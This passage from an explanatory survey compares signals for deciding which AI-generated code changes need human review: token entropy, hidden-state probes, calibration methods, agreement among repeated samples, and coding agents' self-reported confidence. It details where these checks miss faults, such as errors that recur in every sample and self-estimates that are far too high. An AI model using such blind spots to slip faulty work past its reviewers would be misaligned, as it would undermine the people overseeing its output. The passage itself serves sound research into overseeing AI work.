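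With Qwen3-14B, entropy over comment tokens alone had an AUROC of 0.375, which is worse than guessing, because more uncertain comments tended to accompany correct code. Even so, entropy over comments and code together worked slightly better than entropy over code alone.

To translate these figures into a review queue, suppose that scores follow a bell curve of the same width for correct and faulty proposals. With 300 reviews for the running example's 1,000 proposals, an AUROC of 0.66 then finds about 93 of the 200 faults, 0.70 about 103 and 0.78 about 124. (The invented two-grade signal finds 120 with an AUROC of only 0.69 because its single cut falls exactly at the quota.)

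### A more pessimistic comparison

In *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) compared five signals on three small models from 2023 and 2024, with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. They measured how each signal correlated with whether a program passed HumanEval's tests. Entropy averaged over all tokens had correlations of −0.42, −0.23 and −0.22 with passing. These are negative, as expected if higher entropy goes with failure, but Rakasi and colleagues call them weak.

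The strongest signal, with correlations of up to 0.84, came from sampling several programs and counting how many passed the benchmark's tests. A pipeline can't do this for a new proposal unless it already has trusted tests, in which case it could run them on the proposal directly.

The two papers' results on entropy are closer than they seem. Under the same bell-curve assumption, correlations of −0.22 to −0.42 correspond to AUROCs of roughly 0.63 to 0.74. Entropy is therefore useful for choosing which proposals to review first, but far too weak a signal for deciding that a program is correct.

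Rakasi and colleagues also had the model automatically rewrite its program when a signal that takes little compute indicated high uncertainty, for up to five attempts in all. On 155 tasks from BigCodeBench, which tests the use of software libraries, accuracy fell by 3 to 4 percentage points for two models and rose by 6 for the weakest. On HumanEval it fell for all three, but the test set had only 31 problems, so a single problem changes accuracy by about 3 points.

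A weak signal does less damage when it triggers human review than when it triggers rewriting. If the signal flags a correct program by mistake, rewriting can introduce faults, while review wastes a person's time but usually leaves the program unchanged.

### Probes on hidden states

For each token, a model also computes hidden states, which are lists of numbers passed from layer to layer before the model computes its output probabilities. Each of Qwen3-Coder's hidden states has 2,048 numbers. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from these numbers, such as whether a program is correct. It could use information that is missing from the token probabilities.

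In the master's thesis *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) trained probes on four open models from the second half of 2025. The procedure had three steps.

1. Each model wrote ten programs for each of 1,055 competition problems from LiveCodeBench, and the benchmark's tests labelled each program as correct or faulty.
2. Klassert ran the finished programs through the same model again and recorded the last layer's hidden state at chosen positions, such as the first or last token of the code.
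3. The probes learned to predict the labels from the recorded numbers.

The best probes used the hidden state at a single token and reached an AUROC of 0.90. Under the bell-curve assumption, the 300 reviews would then cover about 160 of the running example's 200 faults. More elaborate probes that read many tokens in sequence did not consistently perform better.

The 0.90 figure is for the best setting. Probes could transfer to other tasks and kinds of programming but often lost some accuracy, and Klassert concludes that this is still largely a problem for real software projects. A probe may partly learn how a particular model represents hard competition problems, which would help little with a database migration.

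What a probe learns also depends on its labels. Rakasi and colleagues trained theirs to predict whether repeated samples would behave differently, not whether a program was correct. Those probes correlated with correctness at only −0.20 to −0.48, about the same as simple entropy. A probe of this kind removes the need for repeated sampling but misses the same recurring errors.

Probes can also point to a faulty line. To get training labels, Klassert had another model repair faulty programs with as few edits as possible, and marked the changed lines as faulty. For programs already known to be wrong, the probe's three most suspect lines included a faulty one 81% of the time in the best setting. Finding faulty lines in a mixture of correct and faulty programs was much harder. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (Gros and Devanbu, 2025) addresses the similar problem of estimating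 the probability that a minimal repair would change each part of a program.

Reading hidden states requires access to the model's weights, so a team that rents a closed model can't use probes. A team that runs its own model needs labelled programs to train the probes, and has to train new probes whenever it changes the model.

### Turning a score into a probability

A lowest token probability of 0.55 doesn't mean that the patch has a 55% chance of being correct. If the pipeline uses a fixed threshold, it has to convert the score into a success rate. Platt scaling, the usual method, fits an S-shaped curve to past proposals with known outcomes:

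probability of being correct = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w × score + b))

The fitting procedure chooses the w and b whose predictions best match the outcomes. If it chose w = 3 and b = −1, a patch with a lowest token probability of 0.99 would get 88%, one with 0.55 would get 66%, and one with 0.10 would get 33%.

If w is positive, the curve doesn't change which proposals a quota selects. *When to Answer and When to Defer* notes that such corrections often make probabilities more accurate without improving the ranking.

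Lin and colleagues tested Platt scaling on changes to existing code, which is closer to what a review pipeline handles than writing functions from scratch. Their 14 open models, released in 2023 and 2024, had 7 to 72 billion parameters and performed three tasks:

- fixing 777 bugs in JavaScript and TypeScript code
- repairing 1,041 security vulnerabilities in the same languages
- revising 900 pieces of code in nine languages to address a reviewer's comment.

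Depending on the task, a revision counted as correct if it matched the developer's version exactly, if it was closer to that version than the original code was, or if it removed a warning from a static-analysis tool (which inspects code without running it) and caused no new ones. No tests were run on the revised code.

Platt scaling often failed with scores averaged over the whole revision because these scores varied so little that the fitted curve gave nearly every revision the same probability. With average token probability, this happened for five of the 14 models on exact matches in bug fixing and for 11 on static checks in vulnerability repair. Probabilities this similar are no more help in choosing proposals for review than the invented signal that gave every proposal 80%.

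The lowest token probability worked better because it varied more. After scaling, its expected calibration error (ECE) for exact matches in bug fixing was 0.04 to 0.07, and its values fell in five to nine of the ten confidence bands.

A low ECE still didn't guarantee a useful signal. In vulnerability repair judged by static checks, the same score had an ECE of 0.07 or less for the 12 models where scaling worked. But across the 14 models, its rank correlation with correctness was between 0 (no relation) and 0.18. The probabilities were about right on average but were little help in predicting which repairs would fail.

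The best score also depended on the task. For changes that address a reviewer's comment, averaged scores ranked the revisions better than the lowest token probability but were harder to calibrate. Lin and colleagues suggest that a human comment usually allows several good solutions, so a low probability more often reflects a choice between them than a mistake. For such changes, a team with a review quota might therefore prefer an average, while a team with a fixed threshold would do better with the lowest token probability.

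The scaled scores also limited which thresholds a team could use. For exact matches in bug fixing, the averaged scores never gave CodeLlama-70B a probability above 44%, while the best alternatives supported thresholds up to 73%. Neither would work with the 90% threshold from the running example, though an exact match is a strict test that rejects many working fixes.

### Separate corrections for different kinds of code

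A single fitted curve can't correct biases that differ between kinds of proposal. If proposals scored 0.8 succeed 85% of the time in Python and 40% of the time in Rust, the curve will be wrong for both.

Lin and colleagues addressed this with local Platt scaling. An embedding model turns each task and its revision into a list of numbers, so that similar pairs are close together. A clustering algorithm groups the pairs, and each group gets its own w and b. Revisions that fit no group get either the shared curve or no correction. The table shows the ECE of the lowest token probability across the models.

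| Task and measure of correctness | One curve | Separate curves |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing, exact match | 0.04–0.07 | 0.02–0.05 |
| Vulnerability repair, static checks | 0.03–0.07 (two models failed) | 0.02–0.07 |
| Reviewer's comments, closer to the developer's version | 0.09–0.26 | 0.06–0.18 |

The separate curves helped most with reviewers' comments, which vary more than warnings from a fixed set of rules. These are best-case figures because the clustering settings were chosen for how well they worked on the test items. Lin and colleagues found that 20% to 40% of the test items were enough to choose good settings, which for this task means labelling 180 to 360 revisions from the new context.

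Multicalibration requires the probabilities to be accurate within each of several groups that people define in advance. The groups can overlap, so a long Rust program belongs to both "long" and "Rust". *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation* (Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges, 2025) groups programs by language, length and complexity. The paper's most thorough method finds the combination of group and confidence range with the largest error, fits a correction to it, and repeats until the probabilities stop improving on a separate set of programs.

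The study tested three open models from 2025 on three benchmarks, including McEval, which has problems in 40 programming languages. On McEval, Qwen3-Coder's raw confidence scores for Rust were badly wrong, with a mean squared gap of 0.556 between confidence and success rate. Platt scaling, which applied one correction to all languages, reduced this to 0.250, and multicalibration reduced it to 0.036. Taking square roots gives typical gaps of about 75, 50 and 19 percentage points. Even after Platt scaling, a confidence threshold would have been almost meaningless for Rust.

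Unlike a single Platt curve, multicalibration can change how programs rank, because it uses information about each program, such as its language. A Rust program with a high raw score can end up below a Python program with a lower one. Campos and colleagues measured the effect with the Brier skill score, which is 1 for a perfect signal and 0 for one that does no better than giving every program the average success rate. For Qwen3-Coder on McEval, the score was −0.24 for the raw scores, 0.16 after Platt scaling and 0.32 after multicalibration. Averaged over the three models, language was the most useful single grouping and complexity the least.

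Some of the largest gains may come from failures that are easy to detect. With GPT-OSS-20B on LiveCodeBench, multicalibration predicted success or failure with 93% accuracy, compared with 71% for Platt scaling. But this model failed mainly by producing no usable code. Grouping answers by code length probably helps multicalibration identify those failures, although a pipeline would detect a missing program without any confidence signal.

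A company that forms such groups needs enough labelled proposals in each. It also has to define success, since passing tests and being kept by developers are different targets.

### From short functions to changes across a repository

Most of these experiments used short, self-contained programs with hidden tests, so researchers could label thousands of programs with little effort and compare signals on the same items. The code-revision study used real code, but only in snippets. *Code Is More Than Text* leaves edits across several files and the use of its signals in human review to later work.

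Longer outputs could weaken the signals that performed best here. Suppose one token in a thousand is a harmless near-tie, such as a choice between two good variable names. A 100-token function then has about a 10% chance of containing at least one, while a 2,000-token patch has an 86% chance. The lowest token probability would be low for most large patches, whether or not they were correct, and top-5 entropy could mostly reflect harmless choices.

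Changes across a repository can also fail because the model left out a necessary edit. Suppose the login service checks the attempt limit in both its website and its mobile interface, and the agent updates only the website. Every token in the patch may be correct and have a high probability, in which case a score computed from those tokens would not detect the missing edit in the other file.

The tests are also limited to open models with at most 72 billion parameters, the newest from December 2025. Stronger models may make fewer small slips, and a larger share of their mistakes may come from misunderstanding what the task requires. Token probabilities could be less useful for finding such misunderstandings.

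## Benchmark tests of agreement among repeated samples

Self-consistency is the agreement among a model's repeated samples. A team can measure it even with a closed model because it depends only on the model's outputs. If agreement is low, the pipeline sends the proposal to human review.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method to make models more accurate, not to measure confidence. They had a model write 40 chains of reasoning for each question and took the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. They hypothesised that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, reach the same answer more often than incorrect ones do. If so, the share of samples that agree should also work as a confidence signal.

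Counting votes is easy when the answers are numbers. For free text, one first has to decide which answers mean the same thing. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, group the answers by meaning and compute the entropy over the groups:

semantic entropy = − sum over groups of p(group) × log p(group)

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) explains that two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. The original version of semantic entropy adds up the model's probabilities for the answers in a group. A later version, described in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025), uses the share of samples in each group, so it doesn't need access to the probabilities. Ten answers with one meaning have an entropy of zero, and an even split between two meanings gives 0.69.

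Researchers compare programs by running them and checking whether they behave the same way, because comparing their text works badly. Changing "<" to "<=" hardly alters a program's text but can alter what it does, and two programs with different names and structure may behave identically.

### Grouping programs by what they do

Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, turn this into a rule for accepting or withholding a program:

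1. A model writes many programs for the same task.
2. A model writes test inputs for the task, without the expected outputs.
3. The system runs every program on every input in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no harm.
4. It groups the programs whose outputs match on every input.
5. If the largest group's share of the programs reaches the threshold, the system returns any program from that group. Otherwise it returns nothing, and a pipeline would escalate.

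CodeRefuser, which declines tasks it is likely to fail, groups programs in the same way. The model can make mistakes in expected outputs, so leaving them out removes one source of error.

Suppose a model writes ten versions of the login check from the previous section, with the limit set to three failed attempts. The system runs them on four inputs:

| Programs | Comparison used | 0 failures | 2 failures | 3 failures | 4 failures |
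|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | < | True | True | False | False |
| 3 | <= | True | True | True | False |
| 1 | misspells the setting's name | error | error | error | error |

The largest group has six of the ten programs, so the agreement is 60%. The pipeline accepts a correct program if the threshold is 50%, but sends the change to an engineer if it is 70%.

This result depends on the input of three failures. Without it, nine programs would look identical and agreement would rise to 90%. The system could then return any of the nine, including the three that give an attacker an extra guess. If two programs differ on a fraction δ of inputs, the chance that m random inputs all miss the difference is (1 − δ)^m. If they differ on 1% of inputs, 20 random inputs all miss the difference 82% of the time.

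### Fewer errors, but from two models

Ravuri and Amarasinghe tested functional clustering on LiveCodeBench with 100 programs per problem. About 65% of the programs were wrong. They report that the method cut the error rate among returned answers to 2% when it answered 36.8% of the problems, and to zero when it answered 15.6%. These figures exclude seven problems with more than one valid output, because correct programs for those problems can produce different outputs.

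The 2% figure probably understates how many of the returned programs were wrong. The paper's counts fit only if it is a share of all 212 remaining problems, not of the returned programs. With a 1% limit, the method answered 54 problems, compared with 33 when no errors were allowed, so it must have returned at least one wrong program. One in 54 is nearly 2%, which is already over the limit. By the same reasoning, the 2% setting returned three or four wrong programs, or about 4% to 5% of its total, which is still far below 65%.

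The error rate of zero is also uncertain, because it comes from only 33 programs and Ravuri and Amarasinghe chose the threshold using the same problems. If the true error rate were almost 7%, all 33 programs would still be correct one time in ten.

The pool also mixed two models from 2024. GPT-4o wrote 50 of the 100 programs and Claude 3 Haiku the other 50. The zero-error threshold was 57% agreement, and a group that large has to contain programs from both models. So the best result is partly a result about cross-model disagreement. With GPT-4o alone, at a threshold where it solved about 37% of the problems, roughly one returned program in ten was wrong. For Claude 3 Haiku alone, at about 22%, it was more than one in three. (These single-model figures include the seven problems with several valid outputs.)

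Most of the remaining errors were systematic. In many, the programs had overlooked a constraint or used an unsuitable algorithm, and several made the same mistake. When Ravuri and Amarasinghe removed the problems with these two kinds of error, the method could answer 43% of the rest without a mistake. On HumanEval, using GPT-4o alone, four wrong programs passed the 2% threshold. One of the four problems involved checking whether the length of the overlap between two intervals was prime, but didn't define length. After Ravuri and Amarasinghe added a clarifying sentence to each problem, GPT-4o solved all four with high agreement.

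### What the exponential bound covers

The paper also gives a mathematical guarantee. Let C be the true share of a model's programs that behave like the one it might return, the share one would find with unlimited samples. If C is below the threshold τ, the chance that n samples nevertheless reach the threshold is at most

e^(−n × D), where D = τ × ln(τ ÷ C) + (1 − τ) × ln((1 − τ) ÷ (1 − C))

If the true share is 60% and the threshold is 80%, the chance that the share among 100 samples reaches the threshold is at most about 1 in 10,000. This chance shrinks exponentially as the number of samples grows.

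But the bound covers only how accurately the samples estimate agreement, not whether the programs are correct. If a model writes the faulty "<=" version 95% of the time, 100 samples will show agreement close to 95%, and 1,000 will show it more precisely. Taking more samples therefore makes the pipeline more certain to accept the faulty program. Linking agreement to correctness requires data on past outcomes, as in the calibration sets used by Learn then Test.

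### Counting how much programs differ

Functional clustering treats a program that differs on one input the same as a program that differs on all of them. He, Sharma and David (2026), in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, measure the size of the difference. For each input, two programs are 0 apart if they return the same value and 1 apart if they return different values or only one of them crashes. If both crash, they are 0.8 apart for different errors and 0.6 for the same error. The distance between two groups is the average over all inputs. The better of the paper's two scores, in most tests, compares every other group with the program that the pipeline would actually submit:

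uncertainty = sum over other groups of (group's share of programs × its distance from the submitted program)

In the login example, the "<" and "<=" groups differ on one input in four, so the distance between them is 0.25. The crashing program is at distance 1 from both. If the pipeline submits a "<" program, the uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.175. If it submits a "<=" program, the uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.25. The faulty "<=" program scores only slightly higher because its fault shows up on just one input. Grading differences by frequency makes boundary faults look minor, even though the boundary can be where a login check matters.

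He and colleagues drew ten programs per problem and ran them on ten inputs. On LiveCodeBench, the score predicted whether the submitted program would pass the benchmark's tests with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.84 across four closed models. For the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), the AUROC was 0.83. Semantic entropy, with a language model judging which programs had the same meaning, had an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.69. Under the bell-curve assumption from the previous section, an AUROC of 0.84 would put about 142 of the running example's 200 faults among the 300 reviews.

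The number of samples can be small. With GPT-4o mini, three programs and three inputs still gave an AUROC of 0.78, and took about two seconds per problem instead of nearly six. The source of the inputs mattered more than their number. By default, the system altered inputs from the benchmark's tests to make new ones, but a pipeline wouldn't have such tests for a new task. Without those tests, AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.79.

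It fell further to 0.67 on BigCodeBench, whose tasks often have several valid outputs. For this benchmark, He and colleagues grouped programs by whether their results met conditions in the specification, because exact matching would have put correct programs in different groups. At 0.67, the 300 reviews would include about 96 faults, compared with 60 if they were chosen at random.

### Code-MUE's interaction graphs

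Ren, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Code-MUE*, keep every pairwise comparison instead of sorting programs into groups. Their method has four steps:

1. A model writes N programs, 100 in the main tests, and the system runs them on up to 20 inputs. Half are boundary cases such as zero or an empty list, and a language model writes the other half as typical cases.
2. For each pair of programs, the system records the share of inputs on which they behave alike. These shares are the link strengths in a network of programs, the semantic interaction graph.
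3. It writes the shares as a table with N rows and N columns, divides them by N, and computes the table's eigenvalues, N numbers that add up to 1.
4. It computes −sum of λ × ln λ over the eigenvalues λ, which is the von Neumann entropy, and divides by ln N so that the result lies between 0 and 1.

One large eigenvalue means the samples concentrate on one behaviour, and many similar eigenvalues mean they are dispersed, as *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) explains for text. If programs either match completely or not at all, the eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the samples, and the result is ordinary entropy over groups. Partial matches lower the entropy. The table compares the signals for the login example, assuming the pipeline submits a "<" program.

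| Signal | All four inputs | Without the input of 3 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Share in the largest group | 60% | 90% |
| Entropy over groups | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Distance from the submitted program | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Code-MUE | 0.28 | 0.14 |

The signals scale the disagreement differently, but all of them become more confident when the one revealing input is missing.

Ren and colleagues chose entropy because average agreement doesn't show how the programs are grouped. For example, a 6–4 split and a 7–1–1–1 split both have 47% average agreement between pairs. Entropy rates the second as more uncertain (0.41 against 0.29), but a reviewer might worry more about the first, where two substantial groups of programs seem to reflect different interpretations of the task.

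The tests of Code-MUE covered eight models from 2023 to 2025 and four kinds of task. AUROC was 0.79 to 0.90 on 200 MBPP problems and 0.66 to 0.91 on 200 translations between programming languages, but only 0.54 to 0.82 on 40 bug repairs, the task closest to a code change. These figures aren't comparable with He and colleagues' results, because Code-MUE was scored on predicting whether any of the 100 programs was correct. In a pipeline, the useful prediction is whether the program about to be merged is correct.

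Code-MUE also needs more samples. In a sensitivity test, its AUROC was 0.64 with five programs, 0.77 with 25 and 0.78 with 100. Neither paper's main comparison includes a simpler measure, the share of programs in the largest group, so it is unclear how much the more elaborate measures add.

Ren and colleagues also looked at problems where the model had almost no uncertainty but wrote no correct programs. In one, the task was to return the even digits between two integers. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B's programs consistently returned even integers instead, such as 10 and 12, and its uncertainty was 0.05 out of 1. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had seen the task of returning even integers far more often in training. On another problem, a model's programs used correct logic but ran too slowly. Code-MUE doesn't count two timeouts as agreement, so it gave high uncertainty, which might still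 be a useful alarm for a pipeline.

### Errors that recur in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied cases like the even digits. They call an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning. They used science and trivia questions to test how well several signals separated correct answers from self-consistent errors and from errors that varied between samples.

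| Signal | AUROC, errors that vary | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Probe trained on the same kind of question | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The ranges cover four models from 2024 with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on both sets of questions. Semantic entropy scored below 0.5 in six of the eight cases, so it ranked these errors as safer than correct answers. This follows largely from the definition, because an error that recurs in every sample has almost no entropy, while some correct answers vary slightly between samples. Probes separated these errors from correct answers better than semantic entropy did.

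The frequency of self-consistent errors, in which a model repeats the same wrong answer across samples, matters more than the low AUROC. Tan and colleagues counted these errors and those that varied between samples in Qwen2.5 models from 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models from 1 to 70 billion. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. If this continues in newer models, checking agreement among samples will catch a shrinking share of the remaining errors. A second model may help catch some self-consistent errors, since Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made one.

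### High agreement on hard questions

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested agreement as a confidence signal on a larger scale. In a graduate course, 53 participants drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models (April 2025), for 265,000 samples in total. The questions came from AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The table shows what would happen on GPQA if a pipeline accepted every majority answer with at least 80% agreement.

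| Model | Wrong among all answers | Share accepted | Wrong among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

For GPT-4.1, the threshold withheld nearly a quarter of the answers but lowered the error rate by only four percentage points. GPT-4.1's samples agreed with each other more often than the mini model's did, but its answers were no more accurate, so high agreement no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. Agreement still had a positive rank correlation with correctness in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59. Stopping once the samples had reached a consensus used 60% fewer samples with the same error rate.

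Part of the agreement on GPQA came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same across orders for only 56% of them, and the mini model's for 35%. Both models chose option D less often than chance, whatever it contained. Repeated samples can therefore agree because a model favours a letter, even when it has no confidence in the content.

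Participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions. Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions. GPT-4.1's repeated answers again agreed more often than the mini model's, with the same accuracy. Some GPQA questions may also have wrong answer keys, which would make the models look worse than they are. An exploratory check on Claude models suggested that models from different providers share some of these confident errors.

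### What reasoning does to repeated errors

Ding didn't test models trained to reason at length before answering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same Qwen3 models, from an open family released in 2025, with reasoning switched on and off. Switching doesn't change a model's weights, so differences in training or size can't explain any difference between the two settings.

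Althoubi drew eight samples per problem and measured how often wrong answers coincide. If n of the samples are wrong, and nₐ of those give a particular wrong answer a, the collision index is

collision index = sum over wrong answers of nₐ × (nₐ − 1) ÷ (n × (n − 1))

The index is the chance that two wrong samples drawn at random give the same answer. Suppose five of the eight samples are wrong, and four of those answer 12 while one answers 15. The index is then (4 × 3 + 1 × 0) ÷ (5 × 4) = 0.6. It would be 0 if all five answers were different and 1 if they were all the same.

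Switching reasoning on raised the index in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the index rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA. Several of the increases could have been due to chance, but increases in all ten comparisons would be very unlikely if reasoning had no effect.

A reasoning model makes fewer errors, so its errors come from a different and harder set of problems, which could also explain the rise in the index. To test this, Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems on which the model gave at least two wrong answers in both modes. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems left.

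Overall, majority voting worked only slightly worse with reasoning on. The spread of wrong answers affects the vote mainly when fewer than half of the samples are correct, and reasoning cut the average share of such problems from 37% to 14% because the model was wrong less often. On MATH-500, voting closed about a quarter of the gap between one sample's accuracy and a perfect score, both for four reasoning models and for four models without reasoning.

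The same trade-off would apply to escalation. Suppose reasoning cuts the number of faulty proposals from 200 to 80 but raises the share of them that pass an agreement test from 40% to 60%. Escaped errors would still fall from 80 to 48, even though the test would catch a smaller share of faults. Althoubi's results suggest that reasoning can weaken the test. With reasoning on, the AUROC of agreement for the smaller model fell from 0.95 to 0.92 on MATH-500, and from 0.87 to about 0.80 on the other four benchmarks combined. The larger model showed similar drops. However, when the five benchmarks were taken separately, the fall appeared on only three.

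### From multiple choice to code

Ding's figure of 48% shouldn't be read as an estimate for code. A question with four options has only three wrong answers, so two wrong answers picked at random match one time in three. A program can fail in many more ways, and independent errors will seldom produce the same outputs on 20 varied inputs. Agreement between programs is therefore better evidence against random mistakes. Programs also have no option letters, so agreement between them can't come from a model's bias toward a particular letter.

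Lucky guesses limit the signal on multiple-choice questions too, because no signal can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones. Althoubi calculates the highest AUROC possible for a model that knows some answers and guesses the rest. Google's Gemma 3 12B got 39% of GPQA right, which corresponds to knowing about 18% of the answers and guessing the rest. More than half of its correct answers would then be guesses, and no signal could score above 0.74. Agreement scored 0.61, which looks better against that limit than against a perfect score of 1. A program is much less likely to pass a full set of tests by luck than a multiple-choice guess is to be right.

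The problem of repeated errors carries over, though. Tan and colleagues found it with free-text answers, and Althoubi found that wrong answers coincide more often on open-ended mathematics as well. The even-digits programs are an example in code. Some code also has few possible outputs. The login check returns only True or False, so two programs with different faults will often give the same outputs unless the inputs are well chosen.

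Exact matching can also raise false alarms about code, for example when two good patches word an error message differently.

Like the tests of token probabilities, these tests mostly used short programs. For an agent that edits a whole codebase, ten samples mean ten full attempts at the task, and the pipeline must run each one in a copy of the product with suitable data. Ren and colleagues propose checking the functions within a change separately. They tried this on one method from a Python library, where 18 of 20 samples were correct and uncertainty was low. Checking functions separately wouldn't reveal an edit that every attempt left out, such as the mobile half of a change to the login limit.

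## Experiments that ask the model how sure it is

Asking an agent how likely its attempt is to succeed takes much less computation than comparing ten attempts, and it works with closed models. Researchers have therefore tested self-reported confidence on stronger models and larger changes than they have used for most other signals.

### Estimates before, during and after a coding task

Kaddour and colleagues, who describe the authentication patch that failed despite an estimate of 92%, ran the experiment closest to a review pipeline. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real codebases that average 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks. For each attempt, a separate agent running the same model estimated the chance of success at three stages:

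- Before the work, it saw the task description and the codebase.
- During the work, it saw the steps taken so far, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the run.
- After the work, it saw the finished patch and the changed codebase.

The estimating agents could read and search files but could not see the test results. The table gives their average estimates and how well these ranked successful attempts above failed ones. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals where the paper reports them.

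| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |

All the estimates were far too high. A pipeline that accepted every finished patch with an estimate of at least 70% would have let through 72% of the failing ones.

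The ranking was also poor, so using it to fill a review quota would help little. With AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58, and under the bell-curve assumption used for the other signals, the 300 reviews would include about 62 to 77 of the running example's 200 faults, compared with 60 if the reviews were chosen at random.

For all three models, estimates made before the work ranked the attempts slightly better than estimates made after it, even though the later ones used more information. With only 22 to 35 successful attempts per model, the intervals overlap so much that the difference could be chance. But the experiment gives no sign that seeing the finished patch improved the estimates.

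One task shows how seeing the patch could make the estimate less accurate. The task called for a new dark-mode option in qutebrowser, a web browser built on Google's Chromium engine. Before the work, the agent put the chance of success at 45% and said the main risk was not finding the exact name Chromium uses for the setting. After the work, another agent saw a tidy patch, judged its logic sound and put the chance at 82%, but the patch failed.

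### Confidence that falls for good and bad work alike

Estimates made during a task could save more effort than ones made afterward, because a pipeline could stop a failing attempt early and call an engineer. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, average confidence fell between the 25% and 75% marks, from 67% to 47% for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude.

But confidence fell about as much in attempts that later succeeded. The average estimates for successes and failures stayed within five percentage points of each other throughout. Claude's confidence fell slightly more for successes (46 points) than for failures (38 points), so a rule that stopped attempts after a sharp fall in confidence would have stopped successes slightly more often than failures. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

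Calibration still improved as the estimates fell, but only because they had started too high. GPT-5.2-Codex's ECE fell from 0.32 to 0.19 between the first and last checkpoints, while its AUROC was 0.53 at both.

### Asking for bugs instead of a verdict

Kaddour and colleagues also tried an adversarial prompt for finished patches. They told the reviewing agent that its job was to find problems such as edge cases, failure modes and gaps, and then asked it for a probability.

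On a task from OpenLibrary, an online library catalogue, the patch added a missing field to a list of fields to fetch. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct because the addition matched how the code handled similar fields. The adversarial reviewer followed the data further and found that a later function would still leave the field out of the response. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

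Across the 100 tasks, average estimates fell to about 61% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 62% for Gemini and 47% for Claude. The share of failing patches with an estimate of at least 70% fell from 72% to 45%. Each review cost $0.52 instead of $0.23 because the agent took nearly twice as many steps.

The prompt might lower the estimates by making the agent find real faults, in which case they would fall more for bad patches than for good ones. Or it might make the agent more pessimistic about every patch, which also improves calibration when most patches fail. To tell these explanations apart, Kaddour and colleagues measured the drop separately for patches that worked and patches that didn't.

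| | Drop for working patches | Drop for failing patches | AUROC, ordinary prompt | AUROC, adversarial prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

For GPT-5.2-Codex, the adversarial prompt only lowered the estimates. A team could get much the same effect without it by raising the threshold about 12 points. Platt scaling, which fits a curve to past outcomes, calibrated the estimates far better, with an ECE of 0.01 against 0.30 for the prompt. But it didn't change the ranking, which had an AUROC of 0.58. With a ranking that weak, most corrected estimates must be close to the average success rate of 35%, so at the running example's threshold of 90% the pipeline would send essentially every patch to a person. That is the right decision for an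 agent that fails two times out of three, but a team could make it without asking for any estimates.

For Gemini and Claude, the adversarial prompt seems to have added information, though neither difference between working and failing patches was statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.09). If Claude's AUROC of 0.64 held up, reviewers would find about 90 faults in the 300 reviews instead of 70.

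Combining estimates made before and after the work produced a similar split between calibration and ranking. For GPT-5.2-Codex, taking the lower of the two estimates reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.32. Taking the higher raised AUROC to 0.68, the best in the study, but increased ECE to 0.44. If a larger test confirmed this pattern, a team might prefer the higher estimate when it has a review quota and the lower one when it uses a fixed threshold.

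### Other models and easier tasks

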